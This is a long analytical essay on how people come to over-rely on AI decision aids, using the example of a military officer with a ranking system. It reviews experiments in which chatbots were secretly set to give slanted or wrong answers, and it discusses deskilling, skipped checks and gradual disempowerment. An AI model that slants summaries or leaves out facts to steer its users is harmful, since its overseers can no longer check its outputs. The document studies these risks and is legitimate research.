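The support is less independent than it looks, because the icing experiment is one of the 18. Results also varied between the experiments, and some showed no harm. "Breakdown" here meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand, whereas the officer worries about a system that keeps running and misleads her. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because they see the behaviour of these systems as essentially unpredictable.

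A description also influences people's judgment. The fault trees recommended nothing, but they still changed people's estimates a lot. If a status display left out the families, the officer would draw up her own options from a false understanding of the situation.

### Summaries written by language models

The most direct test of AI summaries is a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers published their hypotheses before collecting data. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written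 it from those same results, with instructions to stress only the benefits or only the harms. A control group of 396 saw only the results.

Participants then answered on six-point scales. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved them towards the side it favoured, compared with the control group. The figure in brackets is Cohen's *d*, the shift divided by the typical spread of answers. Researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

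| Outcome | Benefits stressed | Harms stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (0.09), not significant | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Policy support | 0.06 (0.04), not significant | 0.34 (0.23) |

Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced all three outcomes. That is true of the two kinds of summary tested together, but summaries stressing benefits changed only attitudes. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the effects of the two kinds on any outcome, so the results don't show that warnings persuade better than praise.

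The summary's position mattered less. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, mainly when it stressed harms (*d* = 0.17), but made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. Summaries stressing benefits had more effect on people who were less familiar with the topic and on people who trusted AI more. But the researchers measured familiarity and trust after participants had seen the page, which may have affected their answers.

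The summaries added no facts, so new information can't explain the shift. Nor can extra reading time, because the groups spent about the same time on the page. Repetition might explain it, since anyone who saw a summary stressing benefits saw the four favourable results twice and the unfavourable ones once. No group saw a balanced summary, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the slant. The summaries were also deliberately and completely slanted, while ordinary summaries seldom reverse the tone of their sources. Participants couldn't click on the results, and they finished the task in about four and a half minutes, so the experiment didn't test whether the shifts last.

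Order plays a much larger role in *First Impressions*, a study by Wang, Goyal and colleagues (September 2026). They asked 278 people to judge four Amazon products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags) as possible purchases for a friend. Participants first saw the product description. Half then saw an AI summary followed by customer reviews, and the others saw the reviews before the summary. They rated the product after each step. The researchers made negative summaries by turning the praise in real ones into criticism while keeping the sentence structure, so the positive and negative versions differed in little else.

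Positive AI summaries raised ratings and negative ones lowered them, with negative summaries having the larger effect. When the summary contradicted the reviews, people sided with the reviews, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had predicted. The order of presentation had the greatest influence. People formed their judgement from whichever source they saw first, and only reviews could change it afterwards. An AI summary therefore had much more influence when it came before the reviews than after them, while reviews had about the same influence in either position.

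The two experiments probably found different effects of order because they tested different things. Xu and colleagues varied the summary's position on a page that people saw all at once. In the Amazon study, people saw one source and gave a rating before seeing the other. They may have wanted to stick to that rating, and asking people to decide before they see the AI's view relies on the same tendency. The officer's case is closer to the Amazon study because she gets the list first and the reports later, if at all.

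Participants in the Amazon study consistently ranked reviews as more helpful than AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes changed their ratings more. If people misjudge what influenced them, an army can't find out by asking officers how much its software influences their decisions.

Other studies found weaker effects. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, had 30 people use a social science search engine with and without an AI summary of the top five results. With summaries, participants reported slightly less workload and slightly more confidence, but neither difference was significant. They also clicked on slightly fewer results. They rarely expanded the summary to read it in full, which may explain why it had so little effect. People also use this search engine to find documents they expect to read, whereas someone shopping for bin bags wants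 an answer.

A prepared list can influence specialists too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), Choi and colleagues asked policy experts to find the topics in a set of documents, with and without a list suggested by a language model. The model's lists overlapped heavily with the experts' own but missed some topics specific to particular documents. Experts worked faster with the suggestions but showed signs of anchoring on them. This is an early result, and the models are now two years old. But the task is closer to the officer's than shopping is, and the model missed the kind of topics that people find by reading the documents.

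### Whether the choices get worse

The car experiment compared people who saw a pruned tree with people who saw the full one, but didn't check either group's estimates against repair records. It therefore can't show whether pruning made their judgements worse. The groups who saw the full tree can't all have been right, because mechanics blamed the battery for 41% of failures and students for 26%. The students who saw a pruned tree were plainly insensitive to what was missing, yet their figure for the battery, 43%, was closer to the mechanics' figure than the 26% from students who saw the full tree.

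The search experiment similarly doesn't show which participants ended up better informed, because Xu and colleagues didn't score the answers for accuracy. It does show that a summary can make people like raw milk more or less, and equal shifts in opposite directions can't both be improvements.

The flying experiments come closer, because some routes and some responses to ice are clearly better than others. In both, good advice helped and bad advice hurt. Whether a pilot should want the advice then depends on how often it is good and on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a proposal is sound with probability *p*. When it is sound, it prevents a mistake of cost *G* in a fraction *g* of cases. When it is unsound, it causes a mistake of cost *L* in a fraction *l* of cases. The proposals do more good than harm on average if

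*p* × *g* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *l* × *L*.

The flight-planning results give rough values for *g* and *l*. On the second flight, four of ten sketchers chose the slower southern route and none of the pilots with automatic proposals did, so *g* is 0.4. On the third, the number choosing the poor route rose from one in ten to four in ten, so *l* is 0.3. If both mistakes are equally bad, the automatic proposals are worth having if at least 43% of them are sound. But choosing the slower route wastes eight minutes and some fuel, while choosing the poor route may take an airliner into a thunderstorm. If the second mistake is 100 times as bad, about 99% of the proposals must be sound.

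Groups of ten are far too small to establish these percentages, and the figure of 100 is invented, but the calculation shows why the same degree of influence can be harmless in one setting and unacceptable in another. For the officer, *G* might be an hour's delay at the bridge, and *L* might be the lives of the families in the rear vehicles.

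## Why people stop checking

The officer has good reason to check the system's proposal before she acts, because a bad one could kill the families in the rear vehicles. She could open the patrol reports or ask the system which sightings it left out. But in recent experiments, people often accepted an AI's wrong answers even though they were free to ignore them, and they felt more confident than people who worked alone.

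### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. This is close to what Greengrass calls metacognitive offloading. Shaw and Nave's three experiments had 1,372 participants, who each tried seven short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

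For each puzzle, people could choose whether to consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

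Press reports give two figures for how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) uses 80%, which comes from the first experiment. The other figure, 73%, combines all three experiments, including the parts with time limits and cash rewards. Both figures cover only the cases where people opened the chat. The first experiment's figure drops to about 42% (0.528 × 0.798) when the puzzles on which people didn't open the chat are included.

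Shaw and Nave infer what people were thinking from the answers they gave. They count following the chatbot's wrong answer as surrender, even if the person worked hard on the puzzle and reached the same tempting answer before seeing the chatbot's. The change in accuracy is a better guide to the harm. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If an unopened chat window has no effect, the entire 14-point drop comes from the 53% of cases in which people opened it, so accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points. That is a large effect, but much smaller than "80%" suggests, because most people who followed a wrong answer would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Averaged over the puzzles where this very unreliable chatbot was right and those where it was wrong, people with it scored about 51%, slightly better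 than people without it.

The effect on confidence is harder to justify. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Getting more wrong answers from the chatbot didn't significantly lower the rating. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

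In the second experiment, half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers once they had opened the chat (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it), although a combined analysis of all three experiments found somewhat more surrender under time pressure. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71% of puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. Similarly, the officer may be no more gullible with eight minutes than with a whole afternoon, but less likely to reach a good answer without the system.

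Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to surrender. People who enjoy effortful thinking or did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to. But participants answered the questions about trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The officer can also decline to choose until she knows more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this option, with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash,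 would answer nearly every question wrong.

The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the conditions with stakes, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined.

| Experiment | How the AI's advice appeared | Stakes | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | None | 36% | 6% |
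| 1b | On request, pre-written | None | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, pre-written | None | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request, pre-written | 10 cents | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, pre-written | None | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, pre-written | 10 cents | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | None | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically | 10 cents | 39% | 7% |

In the fourth experiment, which most resembles the officer's situation, showing people the advice without their asking for it made little difference. Without stakes, people with AI answered correctly 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The advice therefore displaced right answers that people would otherwise have given, as well as filling gaps. In the second experiment, again without stakes, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

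With these stakes, declining a question costs nothing, and answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The results of the second experiment imply that people with AI lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, while people without it lost about 8 cents.

Participants didn't know the advice was usually wrong, so its inaccuracy doesn't rule out sensible delegation, as Marcoccia and colleagues argue it does. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest one but were often right about the rest. Someone used to models like these had good reason to expect a correct answer, and 76 out of 100 may be a fair guess at how often a chatbot is right about films. The experiments show that people rarely noticed this model was unreliable, but they can't show whether "I don't know" would disappear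 to the same extent with an AI that was usually right, or whether that would matter.

Offloading can make people underconfident as well as overconfident. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people worked on diagnostic problems with different amounts of help. Those without help had the closest match between confidence and accuracy. Those who offloaded judgement became overconfident, and those who offloaded both memory and judgement became underconfident. Underconfidence can also lead people to stop checking, because people who doubt their own ability have less reason to trust it over the machine's. The officer has offloaded both recalling the reports and ranking the options, so she may underrate herself and defer to the list.

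### When skipping the check makes sense

Checking takes time, and most checks of a good system find nothing. Suppose a system is right with probability *p*, a check catches an error with probability *d*, an uncaught error costs *L*, and a check costs *c*. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. With one, it is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*, plus the cost of checking. A check is therefore worth making if

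(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In the table, *d* is 0.6, *L* is 100 and *c* is 4. The last column adds the losses from remaining errors to the cost of checking.

| System's accuracy | Expected saving from a check | Does the person check? | Errors left | Total cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | Yes | 4% | 8 |
| 95% | 3 | No | 5% | 5 |
| 97% | 1.8 | No | 3% | 3 |

Raising the system's accuracy from 90% to 95% lets more errors through, because the person stops checking. With these numbers, she stops when accuracy reaches 93.3%, and the share of wrong decisions jumps from 2.7% to 6.7%. It doesn't fall back to 2.7% until the system is 97.3% accurate.

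A more accurate system can lead people to stop checking and still result in fewer errors. At 97% accuracy, nobody checks and 3% of decisions are wrong, compared with 4% when a person carefully checked the system that was 90% accurate.

The total of effort and harm from errors falls at each step in the table, even where errors rise, because the officer saves more in effort than she loses through mistakes. That works only if she bears both. She spends her own time on a check, but the families in the vehicles suffer most of the harm from an error. Suppose she feels only half of the loss, so that *L* is 50 for her and 100 for everyone together. She will then stop checking once accuracy passes 86.7%. With a 90% system she won't check, and the total will be 10 instead of 8. An employer can widen the gap by making it harder or riskier for staff to disagree with the system, which raises *c*.

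The size of the possible loss also matters. With a 97% system and the same *c* and *d*, a check is worth making if the loss from an error would be more than about 222. If the loss would be 10,000, a check is worth making until the system is right 99.93% of the time. The officer might therefore sensibly check a recommendation to strike the column, but accept without checking a recommendation to block the bridge.

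Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to a particular night. Suppose a fifth of cases are hard, and a system with 95% average accuracy is right in 79% of those and 99% of the rest. If she went by the average, she would never check, and 5% of decisions would be wrong. If she could recognise the hard cases and checked only those, about 2.5% would be wrong.

*d* depends on how she checks. Rereading the summary won't reveal that it left out the families, so *d* is close to zero for this kind of error, and she is right not to reread it. Opening the patrol reports would raise *d*, but she doesn't have the two hours that would take. If she loses skill through lack of practice, *d* falls further.

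This rule makes the laboratory results less surprising. A volunteer on a fixed fee loses almost nothing by getting a bat-and-ball puzzle wrong, so even a quick check may not be worth the effort. But the rule doesn't justify overconfidence. Someone who skips a check for good reasons should still remember that she skipped it, and be only as confident as the system's track record warrants.

### Authority passes to whoever has the information

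The checking rule covers a single decision. Aghion and Tirole's model of superiors and subordinates, which distinguishes the formal right to decide from real authority, describes how much a person bothers to learn in the first place. For the superior, the gain from slightly raising *E*, her own chance of being informed, is

*B* × (1 − *e* × α),

where *e* is the subordinate's chance of being informed, α the match between their interests and *B* the value of her favourite option. She keeps studying the situation until this gain no longer covers the extra effort.

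Suppose α is 0.9 and the officer's human analysts have a recommendation ready in half of all cases. The gain from learning more herself is then 0.55*B*. If a system has a recommendation ready in 95% of cases and matches her aims equally well, the gain falls to 0.145*B*, about a quarter of what it was. She still has the right to decide, but much less reason to prepare to use it. As with the checking rule, a better subordinate never makes her worse off by her own standards, because she could always go on studying as before.

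Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including lenient rules, the subordinate's reputation, performance measurement, and having several superiors. They argue that a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, but the superior loses control. Software doesn't work harder when the officer overrules it less often. An army that lets real authority shift to a ranking system therefore loses control without gaining initiative, unless the people who build and run the system work harder when it is overruled less often.

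One overseer may also have to supervise many decisions. In slides in the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans considers a person whose judgement gets worse as she monitors more environments. He divides the environments between human oversight and "real machine authority", the machine's equivalent of the subordinate's real authority. An officer watching one column might read a few patrol reports, but with 20 columns she would probably approve most of the recommendations unread, even if neither she nor the software had changed.

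In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an organisation that can give the final decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices may fit the organisation's aims better, but the person will make an effort to learn about the options only if that effort is likely to matter. An organisation that wants this effort is therefore more likely to let the person decide, and may deliberately spend less on making the AI reliable. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2020), Athey says organisations "need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does parts of their jobs.

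### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether a better AI makes people less careful. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, which gave each candidate a real test score to check the recruiters' choices against.

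The recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions told them how accurate their AI was, and they got feedback while practising with it on eight applications. The results below cover the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The results also allow for differences in the recruiters' backgrounds.

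| Recruiter's AI | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Always right | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate, but the evidence for this is weak. On the yes-or-no decisions, the difference is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also reflects each recruiter's confidence, the difference is borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

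The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. If anything, the worse AI made people look harder, and the better one didn't change their effort.

*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. The better AI was right 85% of the time alone, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. They would have done better by approving every recommendation unread. The averages imply that they rejected about half of its wrong recommendations and about a fifth of its right ones. Because there were nearly six times as many right ones, rejecting a fifth of them added far more errors than rejecting half of the wrong ones removed.

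The checking rule above leaves this out, because it assumes that a check never spoils a right answer. If a check wrongly overturns a right answer with probability *f*, it is worth making only if

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c* + *p* × *f* × *L*.

For the recruiters with the 85% AI, *d* was about 0.52 and *f* about 0.22. The left side is then 0.08*L* and the right side is at least 0.19*L*, so their checks did harm even if checking took no time or effort. An officer who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones won't do better by checking them for longer.

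Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while the others read "well" and "some". The wording may have affected recruiters more than the numbers.

Dell'Acqua also sets out a mathematical model in which a recruiter uses the AI's signal to work out the chance that a candidate is good. The recruiter studies the application only if that chance isn't close to 0 or 1, and studying it always gives the right answer. The recruiter therefore makes perfect decisions with a useless AI, by studying every application, and with a perfect AI, without studying any. Any AI in between leads to some mistakes. The model also implies that underrating the AI can only improve decisions, since it makes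 people study more. Both results depend on the assumption that study always succeeds, but real recruiters working alone were wrong 28% of the time. Dell'Acqua notes that effort could instead improve accuracy without making it perfect. A useless AI would then no longer do as well as a perfect one, although some improvements to the AI could still make decisions worse.

### When people reject good advice

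The recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, and had tried it with feedback. They still rejected 15% of its recommendations, and every rejection was a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the rejection of an algorithm's output even where it is more reliable than the alternative. Experienced recruiters were more prone to it. The perfect AI raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters.

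Shaw and Nave cite research in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, and other research in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's. In their own second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give advice too little weight, moving about a third of the way towards an adviser's view when moving halfway would be more accurate.

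People may reject advice more readily when they have other evidence and think they know how to judge it. The recruiters had a CV and years of practice, while people answering the film questions had only their memory. If so, the officer might overrule a recommendation about tactics, which she has studied, but accept the system's count of vehicles because she can't assess it. This is a guess, since no experiment here varied expertise and available evidence separately.

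Even people who tend to surrender check more when they have a reason to. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

| Measure | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 88% | 92% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80% | 58% |
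| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people opened the chat. With rewards and feedback, people followed more of the chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. This fits the checking rule, because a reward makes an error matter more and feedback lets people discover that the chatbot is less accurate than they assumed. The same people received both, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

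Even with rewards and feedback, people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Having a wrong chatbot available lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for people without rewards and feedback. Those with rewards and feedback solved more puzzles without the chatbot, so they had more right answers to lose. The difference between the two drops may not be real, though, because each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot.

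Stakes had a similar but smaller effect in the film experiments. When money was at stake in the second one, people asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, down from 5.4, and their right answers rose from 10% to 17%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know". None of the three experiments that tested this found that it did.

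How much someone uses AI is also a poor guide to how much she checks its output. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dependent offloading, in which a person hands the central thinking to the AI and accepts the result with little evaluation, from autonomous offloading, in which she compares the output with her own reasoning and makes the decision herself. An officer who picks the first option on the ranked list is offloading dependently. If she first works out her own response to the column and then uses the same list to look for anything she missed, she is offloading autonomously.

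Zhu and colleagues surveyed 589 students and early-career workers three times. The two habits were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). People who offloaded dependently were more likely to say they let AI decide which information mattered and what to conclude. This link was weaker among people who kept track of how well they understood a task. These findings are self-reported and can't show that dependent offloading caused the deference. People reported similar immediate benefits from both habits. If the same is true of officers, one who has stopped thinking about the list may find it just as helpful as one who still tests it against her own plan.

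## How reliance feeds on itself over time

An officer who accepts tonight's list without reading it may lose little. But if she makes a habit of it, she may get worse at checking the lists and more inclined to trust them. Her commander may use the time she saves to give her more columns to watch, and engineers may retrain the system on her approvals. If other headquarters use similar software, there may be nobody left to disagree with it. Each of these changes makes further reliance more likely, so reliance could grow without anyone deciding to increase it.

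Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, so they can't show whether reliance grows over time. *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration* (Xiao, Men and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a drop in planning, monitoring and reflection during one AI-assisted task from a lasting decline that builds with repeated use. Its four experiments cover only the drop within a task.

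Researchers have tracked doctors' skill over months, with conflicting results. They have also tracked the range of scientific topics over decades. The evidence on rising trust and on recycled training data comes mainly from single sessions, mathematical models and records that don't follow the same people over time. The claim that employers use the time saved to assign more work or cut staff rests mostly on an argument about incentives.

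### Less practice and weaker checks

Deskilling is losing an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. It can change the result of the checking rule, (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*, by lowering *d*, the chance that a check catches an error. In the table, *p* is the system's accuracy, and *L* and *c* are again 100 and 4.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | Expected saving from a check | Does she check? | Errors left |
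|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer in practice | 92% | 0.60 | 4.8 | Yes | 3.2% |
| Some practice lost | 92% | 0.48 | 3.84 | No | 8% |
| More practice lost, system worse | 90% | 0.36 | 3.6 | No | 10% |
| Same system, officer in practice | 90% | 0.60 | 6 | Yes | 4% |

At first the officer checks the lists, but she no longer works through raw reports herself, so she gets worse at spotting what is missing. Once *d* falls to 0.48, checking is no longer worthwhile and she stops, which leaves her even less practised. The system's accuracy then falls to 90%, perhaps because the enemy has changed vehicles. An officer who had kept in practice would check the lists at that accuracy, but she doesn't. With *d* at 0.36, she would start again only if accuracy fell below 88.9%.

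The trap in this example is easy to escape. At 90% accuracy, each of her first checks would bring a net loss of only 0.4, and checking would become worthwhile again once *d* passed 0.4. If practice brought *d* back to 0.6, each check would bring a net gain of 2. An employer could therefore restart checking by requiring it for a while. She wouldn't restart it herself by following the rule, because the rule is based only on tonight's benefit. The trap is much harder to escape if the people who had the skill have left.

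The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, and the researchers looked only at examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

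This was an observational comparison of two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the new patients may have differed from the old ones. The drop was largest where detection had been highest, as expected if some of the earlier figures were high by chance. Among the five female doctors, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

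The results with AI are also puzzling, because doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than these centres had achieved without it in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with unaided work that had already got worse. A simpler explanation that also fits the figure is that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

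Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of doctors with nearly 28 years' average experience would hardly change in three months. They use this to rule out other trends, but it also counts against deskilling. A change in attention is easier to believe. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less what the tool does reliably and attend more to other parts of the job. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for trials.

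*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified no other direct study of deskilling. But a Norwegian trial measured the same 13 doctors before, during and after using AI, and found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more across 5,013 examinations.

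| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first period and the last. After the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before it was introduced (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69, so sample size probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If AI makes people less attentive only while they are used to having it, both results could be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

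People who learn with AI may fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *Cognitive Task Substitution, Cognitive Offloading, and Behavioral Dependency on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Technologies* (Agrawal, Sutar and Singh, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 85 undergraduates. In a test 45 days later, those who had learned with ChatGPT got 57.5% of answers right, while those who had learned without it got 68.5%. This is a lasting effect on knowledge, but the trial doesn't show whether the students then relied on ChatGPT more.

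van de Sande and colleagues suggest regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. For the officer, such sessions would keep *d* up, and the records would show her commander if it had fallen.

### A run of correct results

Trust can grow even if skill stays the same. Suppose the officer starts with no idea how accurate her system is. After *n* correct lists and no wrong ones, a standard estimate of its accuracy is

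(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

After 14 correct lists, the estimate is 93.75%. If *d* is 0.6, that is just enough for her to stop checking. But a system that is right only 90% of the time, which she ought to check, has a 23% chance of producing 14 correct lists in a row. Her checks also miss some errors, so the chance of 14 apparently correct lists in a row is 42%. If she forgets about the missed errors, any such run will lead her to stop. Once she stops checking, she finds no errors, so every further list seems to confirm that she was right to stop.

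Seeing mistakes may break this loop, as rewards and feedback partly did for Shaw and Nave's participants. The officer may never get such feedback, because her screen won't show that a report is missing and someone else may be told about the deaths.

Researchers have little data on how trust develops over months. The closest large dataset comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

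| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, software development | under 1% |

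The last three rows give shares of the conversations on that subject. The second and third rows are probably underestimates, because the classifiers could count only harm that was visible in the conversation, and someone who regrets sending an AI-drafted message may never tell the chatbot. Even so, severe cases are rare, and writing someone's messages to a partner is rather different from ranking reports for an officer.

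Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. Growing trust is one possible reason, but the people who give ratings may also have changed. The data don't track individual users, so they can't show that anyone came to rely on the model more because it had served them well.

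### Where the saved time goes

Suppose the system cuts the officer's work on each column from an hour to 20 minutes. She could spend the 40 minutes saved reading patrol reports, but her commander could instead give her three columns or move two of her three colleagues elsewhere. Either change makes a check more burdensome, because a minute spent on one column now delays another. With 92% accuracy and *d* at 0.6, raising *c* from 4 to 5 is enough to stop her checking. Once her colleagues have gone, the headquarters no longer has the staff to spend an hour on every column, so it has to keep the system even if the system gets worse.

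Competition may push organisations to rely more on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies with strict human oversight will become less competitive than those that give AI more authority. It also predicts that firms and workers will invest less in a skill as soon as they think a machine will take it over. People then become worse at the task before the machine is ready, which makes the switch more attractive. Military commanders face a similar pressure when they can use the time AI saves to carry out more strikes.

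These arguments are about incentives, and employers may respond to those incentives in different ways. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites field research in which customer-support staff with AI resolved problems faster, and less experienced staff gained most. Staff may spend the time they save on harder problems, or their employer may raise the target, but measurements of speed don't show which. It is also hard to separate the effects of workload from those of lost practice at the Polish centres, because the number of examinations nearly doubled, for unrelated reasons, just after the centres introduced AI.

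A limit on the number of cases per person would keep some of the time that AI saves for checking its output. But an organisation that sets such a limit when others don't puts itself at a disadvantage, so the limit is more likely to last if a regulator or professional body imposes it on everyone.

### Approvals become training data

Many organisations record what their staff do with a system's recommendations and use the record to improve the system. Suppose the officer's system is right 90% of the time, and engineers count every list she approves as correct. While she checks with *d* at 0.6, she rejects 6% of the lists, so the recorded approval rate is 94%, and 4% of her decisions are wrong. If she stops checking, the approval rate rises to 100% and the share of wrong decisions rises to 10%. The system appears to have improved although more of its errors get through, and engineers who retrain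 it on this record will train it to repeat them.

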